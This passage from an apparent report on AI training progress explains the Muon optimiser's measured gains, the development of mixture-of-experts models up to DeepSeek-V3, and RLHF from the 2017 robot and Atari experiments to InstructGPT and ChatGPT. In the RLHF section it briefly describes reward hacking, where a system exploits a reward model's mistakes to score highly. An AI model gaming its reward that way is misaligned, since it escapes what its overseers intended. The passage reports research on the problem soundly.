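|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The only operations are matrix multiplications and additions, which GPUs do quickly. Jordan's preferred coefficients (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315) raise the smaller value from 0.20 to 0.64 in one round, but in later rounds it keeps fluctuating near 1. This imprecision seems to do little harm, and Jordan stops after five rounds. DeepSeek uses eight rounds with Jordan's coefficients and then two with the gentler ones (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

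Muon stores one extra number per parameter where Adam stores two, but it needs slightly more computation. NVIDIA measured the difference on a model with the design of Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each GPU performed 1,051 trillion useful operations per second with AdamW and 1,029 trillion with Muon, a loss of 2%. *Dion* warns that the overhead can be larger than simple estimates suggest, because existing software makes chips repeat some of each other's work. Developers still use AdamW for the embedding, the last layer and any parameters that don't form a matrix.

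Nobody has fully explained why orthogonalising helps. The usual argument is that a few directions dominate the raw updates, while the weaker ones still contain useful information. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found some support for this by comparing two models that differed only in their optimiser. In over 90% of the weight matrices, the singular values were more evenly spread in the model trained with Muon.

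### The evidence for a twofold gain

Muon first drew attention in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. In October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon improved the record speed by 35%, and the next 12 records, by seven different people, all used Muon. A competition is a good test of an optimiser because entrants have a strong incentive to tune the old method well. Each step takes slightly longer with Muon, so anyone who could make the model learn as much per step with AdamW could have taken the record by switching back. The competition's models are tiny, but in a larger test by Jordan's group, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark after 10 hours of training with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW.

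Liu and colleagues, at Moonshot, found that Muon's advantage faded when they trained larger models for longer, because some weights kept growing. To limit this growth, they added AdamW's weight decay. They also rescaled each matrix's update to about the size AdamW would have given it, so that they could reuse AdamW's learning rates. They then trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on about 25 tokens per parameter. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9.

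The AdamW baseline was a serious one. Liu and colleagues searched for its best settings and gave Muon the same ones, which should favour AdamW if anything. Their fitted curves are less encouraging about larger scales:

$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\, C^{-0.052} \qquad L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\, C^{-0.054}$$

AdamW's curve is steeper. If the fitted curves are accurate, Muon's gain shrinks by about 8% with every tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP would fall to about 1.4 at $10^{24}$. The exponents are too close, and fitted to too few models (five), to establish this decline, but they don't support a constant twofold gain either.

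Moonshot also trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, and an AdamW version with otherwise identical settings. The comparison after 1.2 trillion tokens was:

| Test | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.8 | 45.0 |
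| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |

Muon did better on five of the six tests, especially in programming. But the timing of these scores matters, because Moonshot took them partway through a run due to continue to 5.7 trillion tokens, while the learning rate was still fairly high.

Later in 2025 Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, using MuonClip, a variant of Muon that limits how large attention scores can grow. Kimi K2 shows that Muon can work in a very large run, but we don't know how much compute Muon saved, because nobody trained an AdamW version for comparison.

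### Smaller gains after fair tuning

Claims of a twofold gain over AdamW were common before Muon. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of these gains came from weak baselines. The AdamW runs in several papers used GPT-3's learning rate. By tuning only that setting, Wen and colleagues made AdamW training up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimiser with a well-tuned learning rate could therefore have appeared twice as fast as AdamW without being any better.

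They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times Chinchilla's ratio of text to model size. For each optimiser they varied one setting at a time until no change helped. This took too many runs to repeat for the largest models, so they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones. They measured each optimiser's speed by how much text AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss.

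No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were all matrix methods, including Muon and SOAP (a descendant of Shampoo), but their speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size it no longer improved benchmark scores, which averaged 67.2 for AdamW and 67.0 for Muon over ten benchmarks. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and Chinchilla's ratio of training data to parameters.

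They also found that the ranking of optimisers could change late in a run, when developers lower the learning rate. They criticised Moonshot for comparing unfinished runs, an objection that applies to the Moonlight scores.

Even careful benchmarks disagree. Another 2025 study, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two refinements of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000. Averaging out noise helps most when batches are small, and matrix methods such as Muon do relatively better with large batches.

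The best public evidence at a larger scale comes from *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). The NVIDIA team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models and use only 3 billion and 8 billion parameters per token, respectively.

| Model and optimiser | Tokens per batch | MMLU | Programming | Mathematics | Common sense |
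|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion, AdamW | 25 million | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| 30 billion, Muon | 25 million | 73.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30 billion, Muon | 50 million | 74.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| 30 billion, Muon | 75 million | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72 billion, AdamW | 25 million | 74.6 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| 72 billion, Muon | 50 million | 74.9 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

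Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW in both models. That doesn't refute the prediction for 7 billion parameters, because the NVIDIA models were trained on far more text for their size, about 1,000 tokens per active parameter in the smaller model and 125 in the larger. Wen and colleagues had found that Muon's advantage grew with more text. The test scores were mostly close, though with Muon the larger model was better at programming and worse at mathematics.

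Taken together, the studies suggest a compute-equivalent gain somewhere between 1.1 and 2. There is no good public estimate for the largest training runs.

### Larger batches and fewer failed runs

The most notable benefit in the NVIDIA results is the larger batch. Training on 3 trillion tokens takes 120,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens, but only 40,000 with batches of 75 million. A developer with enough chips could finish much sooner with about the same total compute. Khona and colleagues report that AdamW became less stable and learned less per token with larger batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also found that Muon kept more of its data efficiency than AdamW at large batch sizes.

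Optimisers also need to be stable in large runs, and small tests don't always reveal instability. When Khona and colleagues trained a 621-million-parameter model with the standard version of SOAP, the loss spiked early on but recovered. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the same fault ruined the run. SOAP was choosing its directions from out-of-date gradients, and updating those directions at every step with the latest gradient solved the problem.

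DeepSeek says it used Muon for most parts of DeepSeek-V4 because it makes learning faster and more stable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) refines the method by orthogonalising each attention head's query and key weights separately, and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two other leading Chinese models, as evidence that this works. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, now includes Muon with Moonshot's rescaling as an option. Muon is therefore well established among the leading models with published weights. The companies behind the strongest closed models publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they use it.

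None of this amounts to a jump in capability. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a twofold gain equals about six months of that growth, and a gain of 1.1 equals less than a month. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT also found in their ablations that the gains from optimisers were below twofold. Adam was arguably more important than Muon, since large transformers might have been impractical to train with SGD. But Adam had been available for years before GPT-3, and it made the scaling possible without producing a sudden gain itself. Better optimisers have mostly made large runs cheaper, faster and less likely to fail.

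### The lags

Neither Adam nor Muon produced a jump in capability, so neither has a research lag in the sense used for the other cases, but their adoption lags can be counted from publication. Adam's was at most three years, since Vaswani and colleagues used it to train the first transformer in 2017. Muon was used for Kimi K2 less than a year after publication, and more widely among leading open models after about two years.

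David Carlson and colleagues used the idea behind Muon, orthogonalising gradients, in 2015, though for a different kind of network and without momentum. Shampoo followed in 2018. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a method very close to Muon that applied momentum after orthogonalising instead of before. Well-tuned SGD with momentum still beat it in their best set-up, and the paper attracted little notice. Counting from 2015, the idea took ten years to reach a leading model.

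## Mixture-of-experts models: from 1991 to DeepSeek-V3

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its network for each token, which reduces the compute needed for each training step. The idea dates from 1991, and Google researchers gave it its modern form in 2017. It became common in large open models only around December 2024, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. That model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

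### The router and the experts

GPT-3 is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token, and doubling its size doubles the compute per token. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) trace the alternative, mixture of experts, to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. The 1991 design divides a problem among several small networks, the experts, and trains another network, the gate, to decide how much each expert should count for each input. In Jordan and Jacobs's 1994 version, the gate gave every expert some weight, so all the experts had to run and the design saved no computation.

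The modern form runs only a few of them. In a transformer, the experts replace the two-layer network that follows attention, where GPT-3 has about two thirds of its parameters. Each such layer has its own experts and its own gate, now usually called a router. For a token with the list of numbers $x$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_i G(x)_i\, E_i(x) \qquad G(x) = \text{softmax}(\text{TopK}(W x,\, k))$$

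Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $W$ is a matrix of trained weights that gives each expert a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to $-\infty$, so the other experts get a weight of 0 and don't have to run.

Suppose $x = (1, 2)$, there are four experts and $k = 2$:

| Expert | Its row of $W$ | Score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | does not run |
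| B | $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 0.73 | $(10, 0)$ |
| C | $(2, -1)$ | 0 | 0 | does not run |
| D | $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 0.27 | $(0, 10)$ |

The layer's output is $(7.3,\ 2.7)$. With 100 experts instead of four, it would still run only two, so the cost would barely rise.

The router chooses experts separately for every token, and nobody assigns the experts their roles. Despite the name, an expert need not correspond to a subject such as law or chemistry. Shazeer and colleagues found that the experts in their model came to specialise by syntax and meaning.

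### Uneven load

Before 2017, several groups had tried to run only part of a network for each input, without much success. Shazeer and colleagues at Google give some of the reasons. GPUs need large batches to be efficient, and routing splits each batch among the experts. If 4 of 4,096 experts process each word, the average expert receives only about a thousandth of the words. Earlier researchers had also used at most 600,000 images, which is hardly enough to train millions of parameters, let alone billions. Shazeer's team used far more data and pooled the batches. Each GPU processed its own text, but all the GPUs sent words to the same shared copy of each expert.

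The router also tended to send too many words to a few experts. An expert that does slightly better at the start receives more words, learns faster and then receives even more. This leaves the other experts badly trained and makes other chips wait for the chip running the busiest expert. In a test with 256 experts, the busiest received 17.8 times the average load. Adding a penalty for imbalance to the loss reduced the highest load to between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average. It also lowered the loss on new text from 3.68 to about 3.57.

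Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, use a simpler penalty, proportional to

$$N \sum_i f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and an even split, this comes to $4 \times 4 \times 0.25^2 = 1$. If B receives 70% of the tokens with an average probability of 0.55, and the others share the rest equally, it comes to 1.72. Training then pushes B's probability down.

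Some imbalance remains, so each expert also has a maximum capacity. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and a 25% margin above an equal share, each expert can process at most 312 tokens. If the router sends 400 tokens to expert B, 88 of them skip the experts and continue through the residual shortcut.

The 2017 system had a layer of experts between two LSTM layers. One version, with 4.3 billion parameters, slightly beat the best earlier model on a standard collection of news text, using 6% of the operations per word and about an eighth of the GPU time. Another, with 8.7 billion parameters, was the best single model for translation until the transformer overtook it a few months later. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the papers on both the 2017 system and the transformer.

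### Traffic between chips

In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) combined the two designs in a transformer with up to 2,048 experts in every second layer. Their largest model had 600 billion parameters, far too many for one chip, so they spread the experts over 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips. At each of these layers, every token had to travel to the cores that held its two experts, and the results had to return. Engineers had previously hand-written much of the code for splitting up a large model, but GShard's software generated it from a few annotations.

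Using more chips means more traffic between them, but communication time grows more slowly than the number of chips. On a square grid of $D$ chips, the amount of data and the number of links both grow in proportion to $D$, while the average distance grows as $\sqrt{D}$, so communication time should also grow as $\sqrt{D}$. Going from 128 to 2,048 cores should make it 4 times as long, and Lepikhin and colleagues measured 3.75. Communication's share of the running time rose from 16% to 36%.

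They trained the models to translate 100 languages into English:

| Model | Parameters | Average BLEU | Training time (core-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 96 layers | 2.3 billion | 36.9 | 235 |
| Experts, 12 layers | 12.5 billion | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| Experts, 36 layers | 600 billion | 44.3 | 22 |

The 12-layer model nearly matched the dense one in less than a hundredth of the core time. But the dense model had only eight times as many layers, so much of the difference probably comes from its software using the chips inefficiently. The task also suited experts, because a single model for 100 languages is short of capacity and experts add more.

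### Unstable training

A trillion-parameter version of GShard had numerical problems when it used 16-bit numbers for some calculations, and the team left out its results. Sixteen-bit numbers save time and memory but round more coarsely than 32-bit ones. Coarse rounding matters in a router because a small error in the scores can send a token to a different expert.

Fedus and colleagues reproduced the failure in a smaller model. Early in training, the loss was 1.72 with 32-bit numbers and 3.78 with 16-bit numbers. Using 32-bit numbers in the router and 16-bit numbers elsewhere brought the loss back to 1.72, and the model trained 20% faster than with 32-bit numbers throughout. Starting from smaller random weights also made the results more consistent.

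The Switch Transformer also simplified the router by choosing just one expert per token. The 2017 paper had suggested that a router needed at least two to learn anything. This is true under that paper's formula, which applies the softmax only to the scores of the chosen experts. A single score then always gets a weight of 1, so the router gets no gradient. The Switch Transformer applies the softmax to all the scores before choosing. In the four-expert example, this gives B a weight of 0.64, which changes with the router's scores, so backpropagation can train the router.

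### Memory

A chip cluster has to hold every expert in memory, including those that a given token doesn't use. Extra experts also bring smaller and smaller benefits. The models below all use about the same compute per token:

| Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.22 billion (dense) | 1.636 |
| 1.1 billion | 1.505 |
| 2.0 billion | 1.474 |
| 3.8 billion | 1.444 |
| 7.4 billion | 1.432 |
| 14.7 billion | 1.427 |

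The last doubling adds 7 billion parameters and lowers the loss by only 0.005. To save memory, Fedus and colleagues trained a small dense model to imitate a large mixture, but the small model kept only about 30% of the improvement.

Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has just eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, it needs 94 gigabytes of memory, while a dense model that does the same amount of computation needs 26. But Meta's dense Llama 2 70B needs 140, and *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that Mixtral beats it on most benchmarks. Mixtral therefore got better results with less memory as well as less computation, though the two companies' training data may explain some of the difference.

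Memory also affects speed, because a chip has to read an expert's parameters before it can use them. For a single token, Mixtral reads a quarter of the experts in each layer. If a server processes eight tokens at once and the router assigns them to experts at random, the server has to read about 90% of the experts on average ($1 - 0.75^8$). This removes most of the saving in reading, though each token still uses only a quarter of the experts for computation.

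### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek used many small experts instead. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain 256 experts from which the router picks eight, plus one shared expert that processes every token. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256, compared with 28 ways to choose 2 from 8. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, which accounts for most of the model:

$$58 \times 257 \times 44 \text{ million} \approx 656 \text{ billion} \qquad 58 \times 9 \times 44 \text{ million} \approx 23 \text{ billion}$$

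DeepSeek-V3's experts hold about 657 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 23 billion. Attention and the other shared parts add about 14 billion to both figures, which gives the totals of 671 billion and 37 billion.

A strong penalty for uneven load can make a model worse by pulling the router away from the best experts for a token. DeepSeek (2024) therefore relied mainly on a different method. It adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts, lowers the bias by 0.001 after each training step that overloads the expert, and raises it by the same amount after each step that underloads it. DeepSeek-V3 computes its scores with the logistic function, so B, D and A in the earlier example would have 0.953, 0.881 and 0.731. If B stayed overloaded and the other biases didn't change, its biased score would fall below A's after about 220 steps, and the token would go to D and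 A. The bias affects only the choice of experts, and the weights in the output still come from the original scores. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, this method raised the score on school mathematics from 70.7 to 74.5 but lowered the MMLU score from 68.3 to 67.2.

DeepSeek also had to limit traffic between its machines, which held eight GPUs each, because the links between machines were only about a third as fast as those within them. It therefore restricted the router to sending each token to at most four machines. Even so, communication would have taken about as long as computation, so DeepSeek scheduled the two to overlap. Most of the multiplications used 8-bit numbers, but the router kept higher precision, as in the Switch Transformer. DeepSeek reports that it never had to restart the training run from an earlier point.

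DeepSeek-V3 is still awkward to run. The smallest unit that DeepSeek uses to generate text has 320 GPUs. Most of them hold one expert per layer, and the rest hold the shared expert and copies of the most-used experts. This set-up makes sense only for a service with many users.

### What the training cost shows

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count towards compute:

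$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

If all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters had been active, training would have taken about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 18 times as much as it did. The model is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released a few months earlier. The GPU-hour figure for Llama comes from Josephson, and DeepSeek ran the tests on both base models.

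| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 |
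| HellaSwag (common sense) | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Error in predicting varied text (bits per byte) | 0.548 | 0.542 |

Llama took 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3 and 11.5 times as much compute, so each GPU did about 340 trillion useful operations per second in both runs. DeepSeek's 8-bit numbers should have made its GPUs faster, but overheads such as traffic between GPUs probably offset the gain. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100s that Meta used, with slower links, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market.

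Crediting the experts with an 11-fold gain would be wrong, because Llama is slightly better at predicting text and DeepSeek-V3's largest leads are in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had increased the share of both subjects in its training data, which probably explains part of those leads.

The GPU-hours also cover only the final training run. DeepSeek multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get a cost of $5.576 million, which it says excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying 2,048 GPUs, and it does not appear to cover training an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose answers DeepSeek used in post-training.

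### The size of the gain

Controlled comparisons give smaller figures. Fedus and colleagues trained these models on identical hardware:

| Model | Parameters | Loss after 100,000 steps | Examples per second | Hours to reach a loss of 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, dense | 0.22 billion | 1.731 | 1,600 | not reached |
| T5-Large, dense | 0.74 billion | 1.550 | 470 | 131 |
| Switch-Base, one of 128 experts | 7.4 billion | 1.561 | 1,000 | 63 |

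Switch-Base does about as much computation per token as T5-Base, and a version with 64 experts matched T5-Base's loss in a seventh of the time. T5-Large is a better baseline, because a developer who wanted a lower loss would train a larger dense model rather than keep training T5-Base. T5-Large uses 3.5 times as much compute per token as Switch-Base and reaches nearly the same loss after the same number of steps, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 3.5. The gain in training time is only 2.1-fold, because routing and communication between devices slow Switch-Base down.

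Mixture-of-experts models would do less well against dense models in a comparison at equal memory. Switch-Base has ten times as many parameters as T5-Large and a slightly higher loss, so on this evidence a dense model uses memory much more efficiently. Which design is more efficient overall depends on whether a developer is short of compute or memory.

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 2, based on estimates in the literature, and treat it as constant. Josephson instead places mixtures of experts among the methods that work best at large scale, although his team couldn't afford to test one. The 2017 results give his view some support. With a billion words of training text, adding experts helped little beyond a billion parameters, but with 100 billion words it kept helping up to 68 billion parameters. The largest models of 2026 train on far more text than that, so a constant gain of 2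 may be too low for them.

### The lags

The research lag was 26 years, from the 1991 paper to the 2017 records in language modelling and translation. There was no lag if we count from the version that runs only a few experts, because Shazeer and colleagues introduced that version and set the records in the same paper.

The adoption lag was seven or eight years, much longer than for convolutional networks or the transformer. In 2021 Fedus and colleagues blamed slow adoption on complexity, communication overhead and unstable training, and noted that chips and software were still better suited to dense models. At the end of 2024, the two rival open models in DeepSeek's main comparison, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B, were still dense. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, is a mixture of experts, as are both large models on which NVIDIA tested Muon in 2026. Developers of closed models may have adopted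 the design earlier, but DeepSeek's comparison leaves the architectures of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet blank.

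## Training on human preferences: from 2017 experiments to ChatGPT

Better architectures, scaling rules and optimisers make a language model better at predicting text, which isn't quite what users want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between its outputs. Researchers demonstrated it on simulated robots and video games in 2017. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, and in November 2022 released ChatGPT, which used the same method.

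### Why a base model may not answer

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more requests for stories. When they asked it what a list in a short program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and didn't choose one. Both replies are reasonable continuations of a document, since writing exercises often come in sets and questions about code often come from exams. GPT-3 had the relevant abilities, since it answered the programming question in about half of its attempts and could write in French when prompted more carefully.

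The pretraining loss has other shortcomings as a guide to good answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it rewards a model for imitating bad writing as well as good.

### Robots and Atari games

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. People can recognise a backflip, but they would struggle to demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints. They also can't score every attempt, because training may take thousands of hours of simulated experience.

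Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two attempts a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to choose between them. Between 15 minutes and 5 hours of this feedback was enough for most of the robot tasks and Atari games in the study, and about an hour was enough for the backflip.

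Other researchers had worked on learning from human ratings or rankings since at least 2011. In the closest earlier work, by Akrour and colleagues, the tasks were much simpler and people compared whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips instead, which let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons with less than 10 times as much human time.

A reward model makes mistakes, and a system trained on it can learn to exploit them. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting new comparisons during training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations. This method did better than pure imitation in seven of nine games, but the researchers still found some reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward without doing what people wanted.

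### The three steps for a language model

The first step is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labellers, and collected about 13,000 prompts with answers for the model to imitate. Across the whole method, most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

The second step is to train the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and its loss for a pair is

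$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. This treats the difference in scores as the log odds of the labeller's choice, much as the Elo system in chess turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. The underlying statistical model dates from 1952.

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.5 to an explanation of the program and 0.5 to a list of multiple-choice options. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the explanation is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap. At a gap of 3, the predicted chance would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05. If the labeller instead prefers the list when the gap is 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite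 direction nearly three times as hard.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the answer's tokens more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. To discourage the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate, the reward includes a penalty:

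$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the model from the first step. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 100 times more likely than it was at the start loses $0.1 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.46$. If training could continue until the average reward was as high as possible, the probabilities would be

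$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

So the penalised objective reweights answers the starting model could already give. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another and $\beta = 0.1$, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

Before InstructGPT, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had tested RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts. An earlier attempt had gone wrong because labellers liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so this time the team gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. They collected about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

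Some of the improvement came from length, since the models had learned to write longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and imitation. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for. In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers compared the two indirectly, by counting how often labellers preferred each model's answers to those of a third, a 175-billion-parameter model that had been through only the first step. The small InstructGPT won more often than GPT-3 did.

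They also compared some models of the full size directly:

| Opponent of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of language tests | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The prompt in the second row was a serious attempt to help GPT-3, since two researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best one. The FLAN and T0 models did poorly partly because public tests favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

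The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI hadn't used in training. Most of these customers had been using InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. Labellers who had produced no training data also agreed with the main finding.

Preferences don't measure knowledge or correctness, though, so the result doesn't mean that the small model knew as much as GPT-3 or could solve problems as hard. The labellers also hadn't written the prompts, couldn't see what the customers wanted the answers for, and generally skipped questions that required expertise they lacked. Over 96% of the data was in English. Usually only one person judged each comparison, and when two did, they agreed about 73% of the time.

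Separate tests of accuracy were encouraging but less dramatic. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it suggested several possible reasons.

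### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in almost the same way as InstructGPT. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. The trainers then ranked alternative replies, and the rest of the procedure was the same. ChatGPT did have a new base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, which AIwire (2022) describes as trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

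The people who built ChatGPT didn't expect much from it. John Schulman, who led the work, told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about it because they had already finished training the much stronger GPT-4. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested it liked it, but none raved about it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot in favour of more specialised products, then changed its mind in November. ChatGPT's popularity with the public surprised Schulman.

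The training method, base model, interface and price had all changed since GPT-3. Nobody has measured their separate effects on ChatGPT's popularity. InstructGPT and GPT-3 shared a base model, however, so the 85% preference for InstructGPT comes entirely from the further training. Without that training, a model in a free chat window might well have responded to a request for a story with three more requests instead of writing one. The newer base model probably made the answers more accurate, especially about code, but its contribution is harder to isolate because OpenAI's announcement gives no comparison with the older one.

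The chat interface and free access probably account for most of why interest surged in November 2022. Neither the method nor the base model explains the timing. The base model had finished training early that year, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later recalled that developers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months. That must have been an earlier version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes a description of the older text-davinci-002 as trained only to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated samples. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF and came out at about the same time as ChatGPT, so developers had a similar model that week, but the public took to the free one that could hold a conversation. Altman also recalled urging developers to build chat products, with little success, though OpenAI's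 own rules had long barred many uses of chatbots.

### Does it add ability or draw it out?

Davidson and colleagues estimated InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain on following instructions at more than 3,900-fold by multiplying the results of two comparisons. Fine-tuning on example answers brought a larger improvement over a well-prompted GPT-3 than a 30-fold increase in model size would have. Reinforcement learning brought a larger improvement over fine-tuning than a 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate overly optimistic because the training optimised directly for labellers' preferences. The largest GPT-3 had also trained on far too little text by the 2022 scaling rule, so scaling looks less useful in this comparison than it could have been.

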